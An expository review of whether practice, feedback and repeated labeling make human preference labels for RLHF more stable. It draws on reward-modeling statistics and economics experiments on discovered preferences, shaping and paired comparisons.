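# Practice, feedback and repeated labeling as ways to stabilize human preference data for AI training

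## How human preference data are collected and how their stability is measured

Human preference data are records of people's judgments about which of two AI outputs is better. Developers use them for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training AI systems toward aims that nobody can write down as a formula, such as giving a clear explanation or striking the right tone. RLHF relies on judging being easier than producing. For example, most readers can pick the better of two poems without being able to write either. An annotator is a person whom a developer pays or asks to make these judgments. A preference label is one recorded judgment that output A is better than output B, sometimes including how much better.

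*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual pipeline in three stages. Annotators compare pairs of responses. A second AI system, the reward model, learns from their labels to score responses. The developer then trains the main system to produce responses that score highly. The pipeline is based on the assumption that the annotator has a preference and that the label captures it. One reason to doubt this is that the same person often chooses differently when shown the same pair on another day.

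### From one comparison to a trained system

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) illustrates the early steps of collecting preference data. Researchers at Cambridge, Stanford and three other universities recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research tasks, at 14 dollars an hour. Each participant supplied queries from their own ChatGPT history and a profile of personal facts. In each comparison, the participant saw a query and two responses, A and B, side by side. The same language model wrote both, but had access to the personal facts for only one. The participant then marked a preference on a five-point scale from strongly preferring A to strongly preferring B, with a midpoint for responses of about equal quality.

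Such answers are filtered and simplified before any model learns from them. The researchers collected 972 judgments, not counting repeats, and dropped 151 for incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other odd behavior. Of the remaining 821, they used only the 291 with a clear preference. They then trained a simple statistical model to weight features of the two responses, and it correctly predicted 72.8% of the choices of participants whose labels were not used to train it. Commercial developers also simplify the answers. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, notes that Anthropic's early work offered annotators an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, but still reduced each answer to a binary signal, A or B, to train the reward model.

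Most reward models connect labels to scores through the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. With a noise scale added, it reads:

P(A over B) = σ(β × (r(A) − r(B)))

The left side is the probability that the annotator chooses A. The scores of the two responses are r(A) and r(B), and only the difference between them matters. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, large positive numbers approach 100% and large negative ones approach 0%. The noise scale β measures how reliably choices follow the difference in score. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the annotator chooses A 73% of the time with β = 1, 95% with β = 3 and 55% with β = 0.2.

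*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives a psychological interpretation of the formula. Each response has a fixed value for the annotator, who perceives it with a random error and picks whichever response looks better at that moment. The sigmoid follows if the errors have a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped. Under this model, choices vary even though the underlying preference does not change.

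Labels alone cannot determine β, because doubling every score and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that estimating β therefore requires a calibration reward, meaning some items whose values are known from another source, and that the common version of the model sets β to 1. If annotators become more reliable with practice, a reward model with a fixed β will score the responses further apart, even though only the annotators' precision has improved.

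Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. If an annotator chooses A on Monday and B on Thursday, and there is no other evidence about the pair, the best fit is r(A) = r(B). A standard reward model doesn't use the date of a label, so the contradiction counts as evidence that the two responses are about equally good. That may be right, but there are other possible explanations.

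In the last stage, the main system generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the system to produce responses that score well. The labels therefore influence the scores of responses that no annotator has seen.

### What developers make public

According to Lambert, a smaller contract for preference data costs about $500,000 and lasts about six weeks, with weekly deliveries. Buyer and vendor agree on detailed written instructions and use the first weeks for calibration. Buyers expect to discard a larger share of the early batches for poor quality, which Lambert attributes to the two sides still narrowing down goals and methods. Some developers therefore already trust later labels more than early ones, but this is not evidence that the annotators have learned what they prefer.

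Little else is public. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and a description of how its developer collected them; the largest recent releases are the HelpSteer datasets from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Labs normally keep their labeling instructions private too. In his lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert names the instructions for InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, as one of the first public examples.

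*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on what they disclose. They averaged 31% on data acquisition, which includes the sources of new human-made data, the instructions given to workers, and workers' pay and protections. Only three companies (AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer) scored above 50%. The average across all topics fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41, but most of the criteria and some of the companies changed between the two editions, so the fall does not measure growing secrecy alone.

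The best-known developers disclose little about how they collect human preference data. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic obtains human-generated data from internal teams and outside vendors and engages workers through online platforms for "preference selection", but treats further details as proprietary. Anthropic's older research papers include instructions to annotators, but outsiders cannot tell whether these are still in use. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* lists the sources of new human-generated data as "Not disclosed". Later documents add little. Anthropic (2026) describes the training data of its autumn models only in broad categories, and OpenAI's EU-mandated summary of GPT-5.2's training content mentions human-generated text in equally general terms.

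In June 2026 the news site dev.ua described a project at the data company Snorkel to improve Anthropic's coding tool. Contractors with software experience compare code from two models without knowing which versions they are judging. Human comparison therefore continues, but nobody outside the companies knows how its volume compares with that of labels from AI systems. Evidence on how annotators change over time has to come mainly from academic studies, whose participants may work for an hour rather than the weeks a contractor works.

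### Measuring agreement

Inter-annotator agreement is how often different annotators give the same label to the same item. Intra-annotator agreement, or test-retest agreement, is how often one annotator gives the same label to the same item on two occasions. Researchers in language technology routinely report inter-annotator agreement but almost never report intra-annotator agreement. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers in the field and found 56 that reported intra-annotator agreement. In many of those, annotators relabeled the items within a single session, when they may have remembered their first answers.

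The Bradley-Terry model can be used to estimate how often an annotator's labels will match on a retest. If an annotator chooses A with probability p each time, and the two choices are independent, the labels match with probability p² + (1 − p)². For the annotator above, who chooses A 73% of the time, that is 61%. Someone with a fixed preference would therefore reverse about four labels in ten on pairs like this one, so low agreement on a retest does not by itself show that anyone's preferences have changed.

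Raw percentages can also flatter, because two people who label at random will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two annotators agree on 80% of items and each uses two labels equally often, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. If they still agree on 80% of items but each gives one particular label to about 82% of them, chance agreement rises to 70%, and kappa falls to (0.80 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or about 0.33. The same formula works for a retest, with two occasions in place of two annotators.

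Correcting for chance agreement makes different tasks comparable. Kaufmann and colleagues cite an early project in which researchers agreed with each other on about 60% of four-way comparisons, and a later one in which they agreed on 73% of two-way comparisons of summaries. Chance agreement is 25% with four options and, assuming an even split, 50% with two, so kappa is nearly the same for both projects, at roughly 0.47 and 0.46.

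Kappa is undefined when annotators give every item the same label, because chance agreement is then 100% and the formula divides zero by zero. This happened in *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for when an assistant should apply a user's stored preferences, where annotators agreed on all 400 judgments about whether a preference still held. Such data contain no hard cases on which agreement could have failed, so a careful study reports the raw percentage of agreement, kappa and the distribution of labels together.

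All these figures measure consistency rather than validity, which is whether the labels capture what the developer wants to learn. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". Her retest agreement may be excellent even though her labels don't measure what the developer meant by "helpful".

### Why a repeated label changes

When an annotator reverses a label, at least four things may have happened.

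A label may be a slip, made because the annotator skimmed a response or meant A and clicked B. Slips can happen on any pair, even when one response is clearly better. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a 2017 model that allows for slips by assuming that 10% of choices are random, so even the most obvious comparison comes out wrong 5% of the time. In the plain Bradley-Terry model, by contrast, errors become very rare once the gap between the two responses' scores is large enough.

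Annotators may also reverse a choice because the two responses were nearly tied and something trivial decided it each time. Such reversals should be more common when the annotator saw little difference between the responses. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is consistent with this. When ten participants repeated some of their comparisons after three days, they preferred the same response in 17 of the 29 cases where they had first called it slightly better, and in 34 of the 46 where they had called it much better. With so few cases, though, the difference could be due to chance.

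The annotator's understanding of the task may also have changed. Someone who first read "helpful" as "informative" may read it as "practical" after a clarification from the vendor. She likes the same responses as before but now judges them by a different criterion. Her reversals should then run in a consistent direction across many pairs and begin around the time of the clarification.

Finally, the preference itself may have changed. After several hundred chatty answers, an annotator may tire of them and start to prefer terse ones, even though the instructions and her reading of them have not changed. Lambert lists such drift, both during and after labeling, among the ways real preferences depart from the theory that justifies fitting a single score.

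Ghafouri and colleagues describe another case, in which the annotator has no preference and answers only because the task requires it. They mention people who give wildly different ratings to a routine greeting. The resulting labels look just like those from a near-tie, but only a real near-tie is evidence that the responses are equally good.

It is hard to tell from agreement figures why annotators reverse their labels. Abercrombie and colleagues proposed combining agreement between annotators with each annotator's consistency over time. If annotators differ from one another but each is stable, the item is probably subjective; if they are also unstable, the item is probably ambiguous or the work is poor. Their test, with 16 annotators and 50 items from each of four tasks, did not support this. Two researchers classified items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but their classifications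 had no significant relation to the agreement scores, and the two had trouble agreeing with each other. The test was small, but its results suggest that finding the reason for a reversal takes more than counting reversals. Researchers could, for instance, ask annotators to explain their choices or deliberately vary the instructions.

### Three interventions and three questions

Under the discovered preference hypothesis from economics, people have stable preferences and learn to act on them through practice, incentives and feedback. If this is true of annotators, their later labels should reflect what they want better than their earlier ones. Before relying on this, developers need to know whether experience makes an annotator's comparisons more consistent, and whether rounds of feedback reveal preferences the annotator already had or teach a rubric, the written criteria that the developer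 wants applied. They also need to know how a value learner, meaning any system that infers what people want from their judgments or choices, should weight early judgments against late ones.

The answers depend on distinguishing practice, feedback and repeated labeling. Practice means making many judgments of the same kind. It can work without anyone telling annotators anything, and it might reduce slips, help them notice what they care about, or merely make them quick and mechanical. With feedback, annotators learn how their labels compare with a reference, their colleagues' labels or the rubric. This gives them outside information and a standard to conform to, so agreement can rise whether or not the labels come closer to what the annotators themselves prefer.

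Repeated labeling means collecting more than one label for the same item, from one annotator or from several. If each label favors the better response 73% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of three labels favors it 82% of the time, even if the annotators themselves don't improve. Repeated labels are also needed to measure how practice and feedback affect consistency. They do not correct a shared misreading of the task, because three annotators who misread the instructions in the same way will outvote one who read them correctly.

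In commercial work, practice, feedback and repeated labeling usually occur together. By the last week of a contract, an annotator may have judged thousands of pairs, received several rounds of corrections and labeled some items more than once. If her labels have become more consistent by then, researchers cannot tell from the improvement alone which of the three caused it.

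## The argument that practice reveals preferences, premise by premise

The case for trusting experienced annotators more than new ones comes from economics. It has three premises:

1. Choice anomalies, meaning systematic patterns of choice that standard theories of rational preference rule out, shrink when people choose repeatedly.
2. They shrink because people discover preferences they already had.
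3. Annotation supplies the conditions that produce this effect.

It would follow that experienced annotators' labels lie closer to what they really prefer. But people in laboratories might become more consistent for some reason other than discovering their preferences. And even if they do discover them, annotators may work under conditions too different for practice to have the same effect.

### Plott's hypothesis and its conditions

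Charles Plott, an economist at Caltech, proposed the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). Other researchers had been collecting anomalies for years, often from experiments in which people faced an unfamiliar choice only once. Plott responded that people are prone to all kinds of biases in a new task, and that their choices express stable preferences only after they have had enough experience, with enough at stake.

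Lindsay (2008), in *An Experimental Investigation of the Impact of Experience on Loss Aversion*, summarizes the argument in three stages. People's behavior at first looks partly random, then they settle into stable strategies, and finally they come to expect others to be rational too. The last stage matters in a market but hardly at all to an annotator judging alone.

Lindsay also reports the game theorist Ken Binmore's 1999 view that economists should expect their theories to predict laboratory behavior only if the problem is simple and looks simple to the participants, the incentives are adequate, and there is enough time for trial and error. These conditions are reasonable, but they make the hypothesis hard to refute, because whenever an anomaly persists, a defender can reply that the participants needed higher stakes or more rounds.

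The hypothesis could also be true but of little practical use. Lindsay points out that people may not yet have discovered their preferences when they face the decisions that matter. An annotator who discovers her preferences only in the last week of a contract has already produced most of her labels. Whether there is always a true preference to find is a separate dispute. *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (Sugden, 2024) recounts that Kahneman, a psychologist, challenged Plott on this from the start.

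### How often repetition removes anomalies

Much of the evidence concerns two anomalies. One is the gap between buying and selling prices. People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and the difference is larger than standard theory allows.

The other is preference reversal. Many people choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the long shot. This leaves them open to exploitation. Suppose someone prices the long shot at £5 and the safer bet at £3, but prefers the safer bet. A trader can sell her the long shot for £5, swap it for the safer bet and buy that back for £3, leaving her with neither bet and £2 less.

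Experimenters often study these anomalies with a Vickrey auction. Each participant states the most she would pay for an item, and the organizer sets the price at one of the bids, such as the second highest. Everyone who bid more buys at that price. Honest bidding is the best strategy, because a buyer's own bid decides whether she buys but not what she pays. Selling auctions work the same way in reverse. After each round, the participants learn the price and bid on the same item again.

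In most of the repeated-market experiments that Lindsay reviewed, the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed or closed. But it persisted when people traded coffee mugs in a market with buyers and sellers, and when they priced food safety over 20 rounds.

Experience outside the laboratory seems to help too. Lindsay describes a study in which the economist John List gave people at a sports-card show either a mug or some chocolate and let them swap. Among ordinary visitors, 77% of those who started with the mug favored it, against 19% of those who started with the chocolate. Among dealers the figures were 53% and 56%, so their starting gift made no clear difference. But people who are less attached to their possessions may be more likely to become dealers. To address this, List (2011), in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, deliberately gave people market experience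 and found that experience alone can remove an anomaly.

Preference reversals are more persistent, though they fade quickly when experimenters exploit them. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, describe a 1990 experiment in which anyone who answered inconsistently had to go through a losing cycle of trades like the one above. Participants soon learned to avoid this, even with new bets. But the economists note that ordinary life rarely punishes inconsistency so promptly, except in confidence tricks. Annotators don't lose money this way when their labels contradict each other.

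Without such punishment, the results are less encouraging. Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009), in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones*, ran repeated auctions to test whether market experience would remove preference reversals. The usual reversal disappeared after some exposure, but with more exposure the opposite reversal emerged, in which people chose the long shot but put a higher price on the safer bet. If the experiment had ended between these two stages, its results would have appeared to support the discovered preference hypothesis.

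So the first premise is true of some anomalies in some settings. Practice often narrows the gap between buying and selling prices. But Sugden, reviewing a series of tests he ran with three colleagues, reports that violations of standard theory often persisted even when participants had repeated experience and real incentives.

### Discovery, learning the rules, or following the price

Braga and Starmer (2005), in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis*, discuss the interpretation that anomalies are errors in how people state their preferences and do not contradict the standard theory of those preferences. If so, an anomaly shrinks because people make fewer errors, which could result from either of two kinds of learning.

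People who repeat a valuation task can learn what the item is worth to them. This is value learning, and the second premise requires it. (The learner here is the person, not an AI system inferring her preferences.) They can also learn how the task works, which is institutional learning. For example, people who are used to haggling may start by bidding low and asking high. Once they realize that haggling gains them nothing in a Vickrey auction, their buying and selling prices move closer together, although they know no more than before about what the item is worth to them. Institutional learning matters more in a laboratory than in a shop. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025), which compares experiments with supermarket purchases, notes that laboratory participants have to learn abstract rules that play no part in their daily lives.

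Annotators also have to learn rules, such as what the middle of the scale means. Learning them should reduce slips, but most of the gain probably comes early, so this kind of learning gives little reason to think that labels keep getting closer to the annotator's preferences after thousands of comparisons.

Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2003), in *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?*, tested another rival, the shaping hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, people with only a vague idea of an item's value use the last market price as a cue, even when that price contains no relevant information. Someone who thinks a bet is worth between £2 and £5 to her, and has just seen it sell for £4, may bid close to £4 next time.

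Shaping can close the gap between buying and selling prices even if no one discovers what an item is worth to them. In a second-price buying auction, the price is the second-highest bid, so most participants see a price above their own bid, and shaping pulls their bids up. In a second-price selling auction, the price is the second-lowest asking price, so most participants see a price below their own and lower theirs. Lindsay also describes an experiment with coffee mugs in which ten participants took part in ninth-price auctions. There the buying price came from the bottom of the range and the selling price from the top, and the gap widened. If the participants had only been discovering what a mug was worth to them, the pricing rule should not have mattered.

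Loomes, Starmer and Sugden's 2003 experiment used the median bid as the price, which removes this bias. The gap for two lotteries still closed over six rounds. But the experiment also found evidence that bids moved toward earlier prices, so it was unclear how much of the change came from people discovering their preferences.

Loomes and colleagues designed their next experiment, written up in 2007 and published in 2010, to separate the two hypotheses more sharply. They argued that the most credible way for people to learn their own preferences through trading in a market is by correcting errors that lead to bad trades. Suppose a bet is worth £3 to someone who bids £5. If the price is £4, she has overpaid and should bid less next time. If the price is £6, she buys nothing, so she has no reason to change her bid. Only people whose errors lead to bad trades have a reason to correct them, and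 they tend to be those who value the item at close to the market price. After enough rounds, the market price should therefore be free of anomalies, even if many individual bids are not.

Shaping, by contrast, should draw bids toward the price without changing the price itself. Suppose five people bid £2, £3, £4, £5 and £6, and the median, £4, becomes the price. If everyone then moves halfway toward it, the new bids are £3, £3.50, £4, £4.50 and £5, and the price is still £4. A change in median prices over the rounds is therefore evidence of something other than shaping.

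The participants were 175 students in 33 groups. They bought and sold two bets, a 19% chance of £18 and an 81% chance of £4, in auctions of six rounds each. At the end they chose between the two bets. A random draw then selected one round, or the choice, to count for real money.

The results for the price gap fit the discovered preference hypothesis. The average gap between the median selling and buying valuations fell from £1.65 in the first round to £0.20 in the last for the long shot, and from £0.38 to £0.15 for the safer bet. Neither final gap was statistically distinguishable from zero. Across all participants, significant gaps of £0.53 and £0.40 remained, as one would expect if some people's errors never cost them anything.

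Preference reversals hardly changed. With selling prices, 49 participants showed the usual reversal in the first round and 42 in the last, while the opposite reversal rose from 10 participants to 19, so the total went from 59 to 61. With buying prices, the usual reversals went from 39 to 41 and the opposite ones from 10 to 12. Participants who priced both bets close to the market price should have learned the most, but they did no better. Each person chose between the bets only once, so their choices might have shifted with practice. Loomes and colleagues doubt it, because people who make long series of such choices usually become more cautious, which would produce more of the usual reversals.

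If people had been discovering a single coherent set of preferences, both anomalies should have faded. The authors suggest that the two have different causes. The price gap may come from haggling habits, or from a reluctance to part with things, which weakens as people get used to trading. Reversals may come from how people work out a price. If they start from the £18 prize and do not adjust far enough for the low odds, they will overvalue the long shot, and nothing in the auction shows them the mistake. On this account, much of the effect of repetition was institutional learning.

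Later experiments show that shaping can be strong. Tufano (2008), in *Are 'True' Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, offered 200 students money to drink a mixture of vinegar and a sports drink. They all tasted a sample first so they knew what they were pricing. Tufano randomly divided the students into 32 markets, each with its own median price. If people were discovering their true valuations, average valuations should have stayed about the same across markets. Under shaping, valuations in each market should have drifted toward that market's price, and they did. Differences between markets accounted for 17% of the variation in valuations in the first round and 57% in the sixth.

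Tufano also estimated how quickly people followed the price, using this model:

new bid = old bid + θ × (last price − old bid)

With θ = 0 people ignore the price, and with θ = 1 they copy it. The estimate was 0.77, so a person who had asked for £1 and then saw a price of £2 would ask for about £1.77 next. This estimate is probably too high, because a bid that is unusually far from the price by chance will tend to move back toward it even if the person ignores the price. The growing differences between markets are better evidence that prices influence bids.

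Isoni, Brooks and colleagues (2016), in *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?*, tested whether market experience can undo the effect of irrelevant cues on preferences. Participants priced a lottery with a 95% chance of £1 and a 5% chance of £50. Beforehand, they predicted its price in another group by choosing from a list of ranges, which emphasized high prices for half of them and low prices for the other half. In the first round, the average market price was £10.19 in the high groups and £6.90 in the low groups. After eight rounds, the averages were £6.33 and £4.38, so trading reduced the list's influence but did not remove it. Isoni and colleagues conclude that people probably have underlying preferences of some form, but that irrelevant cues can have a lasting effect on how they express them.

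Some studies find little evidence of shaping. Braga and colleagues saw little sign of bids moving toward earlier prices, but strong evidence that people bid less after a bad result. In an auction experiment on food safety, which Loomes and colleagues mention, the effect was small and disappeared when participants had fuller information about the goods. Shaping is probably strongest when people are unsure what something is worth to them, so the second premise is weakest in the cases where discovery would be most useful.

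### What feedback added in the Allais experiment

Auction participants practice and see prices at the same time. An experiment by Van de Kuilen and Wakker (2006), in *Learning in the Allais Paradox*, involved no market price and separated practice from feedback. It used a version of the Allais paradox, which consists of two related choices. For example:

- Choice 1: $3,000 for certain, or an 80% chance of $4,000.
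- Choice 2: a 25% chance of $3,000, or a 20% chance of $4,000.

The second choice is the first with both chances of winning divided by four. Under expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, a person weighs the value of each prize by its probability. If u(x) is the value she puts on winning x dollars, and u(0) = 0, she takes the certain $3,000 only if u(3,000) is at least 0.8 × u(4,000). Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25 × u(3,000) and 0.2 × u(4,000), so she should also take the $3,000 option in the second choice, but many people switch to the $4,000 option.

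Van de Kuilen and Wakker gave 52 people 15 pairs of choices like this. Half of them got feedback by experiencing the results of their choices, and the other half got none. In the published data, which include every choice, only the group with feedback improved. Its violations of the theory fell from 61 out of 130 in the first five pairs to 37 in the last five, while the other group's rose from 82 to 87. But both groups were small, and they differed from the start, with 12 of 26 people violating the theory on the first pair in one group and 18 of 26 in the other.

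It is less clear what participants learned from the feedback. Most of the improvement came from pairs of choices in which people took the riskier option both times. These rose from 44 in the first five to 63 in the last five, while pairs with the safer option both times rose only from 25 to 30. Perhaps participants discovered that they minded risk less than they had thought. But the riskier option in these tests normally pays more on average, so they may instead have noticed this and made a rule of choosing it. Their choices would become more consistent either way, but they would have discovered a preference only in the first case.

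Feedback is not always necessary for improvement. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024) found in *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility* that people who repeated the same choices between lotteries became more consistent without feedback.

### How annotation differs from the laboratory

The third premise is about annotators' working conditions. Annotators have an advantage on one of Binmore's conditions, time. Lindsay quotes two economists who suspected that useful mental skills develop over days or years rather than the one to three hours of a typical experiment. An annotator on the six-week contract that Lambert describes has far more time to learn than any participant in these auctions, so laboratory results may understate the effect of practice.

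In the auctions, however, people priced the same bet six or eight times in a row. An annotator usually sees a new request and two new responses each time, so what she learns has to carry over to new items. Some lessons do carry over. List's sports-card dealers behaved consistently when trading mugs and chocolate, which they did not trade for a living, but they had probably learned something general about trading. An annotator might similarly learn to stop assuming that a longer answer is better.

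It is harder for an annotator to find out what she values, and whether she does depends on which comparisons she sees. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026), a theoretical paper on how consumers learn their tastes, argues that more experience does not necessarily lead to better learning, because learning also depends on which goods people encounter and in which combinations. If the more accurate response is also the friendlier one in every pair an annotator sees, she could judge a thousand pairs without finding out which quality matters more to her. Whoever selects the pairs therefore influences how much she can learn from practice.

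The stakes differ too. In the auctions, a participant who misjudged her own preferences could end up with a bet she did not want or miss one she did. Annotators usually receive the same pay whether or not a label reflects their preference. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, for instance, earned an hourly rate. Employers can penalize careless work, but only by comparing labels with something, such as a colleague's answer or an attention check. This rewards annotators for matching the comparison rather than for expressing their own preferences. Better pay might well make them more careful without solving this problem.

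That comparison is also the closest equivalent in annotation to a market price, and it probably influences people more. Someone who values a bet at £3 is right not to buy it at £4, and the price gives her no reason to change her mind. A reference label, by contrast, is normally presented as correct. If people follow uninformative prices, annotators are likely to follow labels they are told are correct. Employers often want them to, since feedback is partly meant to teach the rubric. An annotator who receives no feedback avoids this influence, but she has only her own reflection to correct her errors.

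Finally, annotators rarely experience the consequences of the response they chose. For example, someone who prefers the more confident of two answers about a medicine does not then take the medicine. Annotators therefore miss the kind of feedback that seemed to help in the Allais experiment.

This may matter less than it seems, because experiencing outcomes does not always help. In one of Lindsay's experiments, the gap between buying and selling prices shrank when participants did not learn the results of their lotteries after each round, and persisted when they did. Humphrey, Lindsay and Starmer (2012) found that practice in choosing made people more willing to swap something they owned, but having consumed the goods beforehand made no difference.

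The best reply in defense of annotation is that annotators read the responses they judge, so they partly experience them on the spot. For a joke or a poem, reading is most of the experience. An annotator can also tell whether an explanation made sense to her or whether its tone irritated her. Someone pricing a lottery has less to go on, because he has to imagine winning or losing. The annotator's position is even better if she wrote the request herself, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, because she knows what she wanted from the answer.

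The reply works only for qualities that a reader can notice by reading. A false answer can be a pleasure to read, and code that looks elegant may fail when someone runs it. Direct experience does not always prevent shaping either, since Tufano's students had tasted the drink and still followed the price. But their task was harder than most annotators' tasks, because it is easier to say which of two drinks tastes better than to say how many pence you would need to be paid to drink the worse one. A plain choice between A and B may therefore be less open to shaping than a rating of how much better A is.

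If this is right, practice should reveal preferences most when annotators make simple choices about tone, clarity or humor, and least when they rate how strongly they prefer advice they will never follow.

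## What practice does to paired comparisons in economics experiments

In the auctions, people saw a market price after every round. Annotators usually get no such feedback, so their work is closer to paired comparison experiments, in which people make a long series of choices between two items, presented in random order, with no market and no correction. If choices become more consistent in these experiments, feedback cannot be the reason.

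### 155 choices in a row

Peterson and Brown (1998), in *Economic valuation by the method of paired comparison*, used paired comparisons to test how reliably people rank goods and sums of money. Kingsley (2006), in *Preference Uncertainty, Preference Refinement and Paired Comparison Choice Experiments*, reanalyzed their data to see how practice affected people's choices.

The participants, 327 students at Colorado State University, chose among 10 goods and 11 sums of money from $1 to $700. Four of the goods were private, such as a restaurant meal worth up to $15 or a $500 airline certificate. The other six, such as a wildlife refuge or more parking on campus, would benefit many people. Each student made 155 choices, covering every pair of goods and every good against every sum, in random order. They said which of the two they would rather have for free, but the choices were hypothetical.

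No independent measure exists of what a parking garage is worth to a student, so Peterson and Brown looked for choices that were inconsistent with the student's other choices. They ranked the items by how often the student had chosen each one, then flagged any choice of a lower-ranked item over a higher-ranked one.

Suppose a student prefers the airline certificate to a clothing certificate and to the meal, the clothing certificate to the meal and to the parking, and the meal to the parking. She then picks the parking over the airline certificate. The two certificates have two wins each, and the meal and the parking have one each. Only her last choice favors an item with fewer wins, so the method flags only that one. In simulations with 21 items, about 72% of flagged choices were real inconsistencies, and the rest were false alarms.

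The method flagged 3,688 of the students' 50,685 choices, or about 7%. The share fell as students worked through the sequence. Brown, Kingsley and colleagues (2008), in *Reliability of individual valuations of public and private goods*, report the same trend for a large set of such judgments. People also answered faster as they went on. Choices about private goods were slightly more reliable than choices about public ones.

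After each student's 155 choices, the computer repeated all the flagged ones and ten others, without announcing that a new part had begun. The students reversed 61% of the flagged choices but only 9% of the others.

This suggests that most flagged choices were mistakes by the students' own standards. The evidence that the students learned is the falling share of flagged choices, not the reversals, which can happen without learning. Someone who always has an 80% chance of choosing A over B will sometimes choose B, and if the experimenter then repeats the question, she will switch to A 80% of the time.

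### A narrowing spread of values

Kingsley explains the trend with a model that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published in 1927. It works like the Bradley-Terry model, except that a person's impressions of an item follow a bell curve around its average value. If A and B have average values a and b, and each curve has a standard deviation, or spread, of s, then:

P(A over B) = Φ((a − b) / (√2 × s))

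Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given number and plays the same role as the sigmoid in the Bradley-Terry model. The formula includes √2 because both impressions vary.

In this model, practice narrows the curves while their centers stay where they are. Kingsley calls this preference refinement. To measure it, he let the spread depend on j, the position of a choice in the sequence. The best fit, in dollars, was 203 + 305/j for private goods and 370 + 334/j for public ones. The second term was statistically significant for both, so noise fell with practice. For two goods whose average values differ by $200, the fitted curves imply the following:

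| Position in the sequence | Spread, private goods | Chance of choosing the better one | Spread, public goods | Chance of choosing the better one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st choice | $508 | 61% | $704 | 58% |
| 10th choice | $234 | 73% | $403 | 64% |
| 155th choice | $205 | 75% | $372 | 65% |

The scale parameter of the Bradley-Terry model is inversely proportional to the spread of the noise, so it would rise about 2.5-fold for private goods and 1.9-fold for public ones from the first choice to the last. Nearly all of the rise comes within the first ten choices, partly because the formula makes half of the extra noise disappear by the second choice. Kingsley chose the formula after rougher checks had shown noise falling and then leveling off, so the general shape is credible, but the exact figures for the first few choices are not.

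Practice also mattered less than how close the items were. In a separate analysis, Kingsley estimated how the chance of a flag depends on a choice's position in the sequence and on the gap between the two items' win counts. Going from the first choice to the last reduced the chance of a flag about as much as widening the gap by one or two wins.

The model's biggest weakness is Kingsley's assumption that average values never changed and that all students shared them. The estimated spread therefore includes differences between students, which is probably one reason it is hundreds of dollars. The estimate would also have fallen if the students' tastes had grown more alike during the session, even if nobody had become more reliable.

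Discovering a preference may also shift the center of a person's valuations. A student who realizes halfway through an experiment that she would never use an airline certificate will value it less from then on. *The Effects of Experience on Preference Uncertainty* (Czajkowski, Hanley and LaRiviere, 2012) models experience as Bayesian updating, in which people revise their beliefs about their own tastes as they learn more. Such updating normally changes a person's best guess as well as making her more certain of it.

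Kingsley and Brown (2010), in *Preference uncertainty, preference learning, and paired comparison experiments*, conclude that people get better at telling items apart as they compare them, and that methods which allow for such experience may yield better-founded values. The first claim is well supported, but the second holds only if the later choices are closer to what people want, which a falling spread cannot show.

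### Separating noise from taste

Choice surveys can better separate changes in noise from changes in taste. In these surveys, people choose between options that differ in several features, usually including price, and economists estimate how much weight they give to each feature. As with reward models, choices reveal only each weight multiplied by the noise scale. But a change in noise multiplies all the estimated weights by the same factor, while a change in taste usually alters their ratios.

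Suppose a shopper's early choices of chicken imply a weight of 2 on organic meat and 1 on each euro of price, so that she would pay €2 extra for organic. If her later choices imply weights of 4 and 2, she would still pay €2 extra, and her choices have only become more consistent. If they imply 2 and 2, she would now pay only €1 extra, so her taste has changed.

*The first time is the hardest* (Carlsson, Mørkbak and Olsen, 2012) reports a survey about chicken breast fillets in which the last eight of 16 choices repeated the first eight. Noise was lower in the second half, mainly because it had been very high in the first two choices. The weight on price also changed. In Carlsson and colleagues' 2010 working paper on the same survey, only the first choice was noticeably noisier than the rest. Willingness to pay rose for two of the four features, but the differences were no longer significant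 when the first choice was excluded. Carlsson and colleagues took this as a sign that people had mostly learned how the task worked, though in the published version they allow for limited learning about preferences too.

One remedy is to start with a practice question that does not count. *Learning how to choose*, a study of such questions, cautions that they may introduce their own bias, because the prices in them can influence later answers. Practice pairs could affect annotators in a similar way. If both responses in the first pair are excellent, the ordinary ones that follow may look worse than they are.

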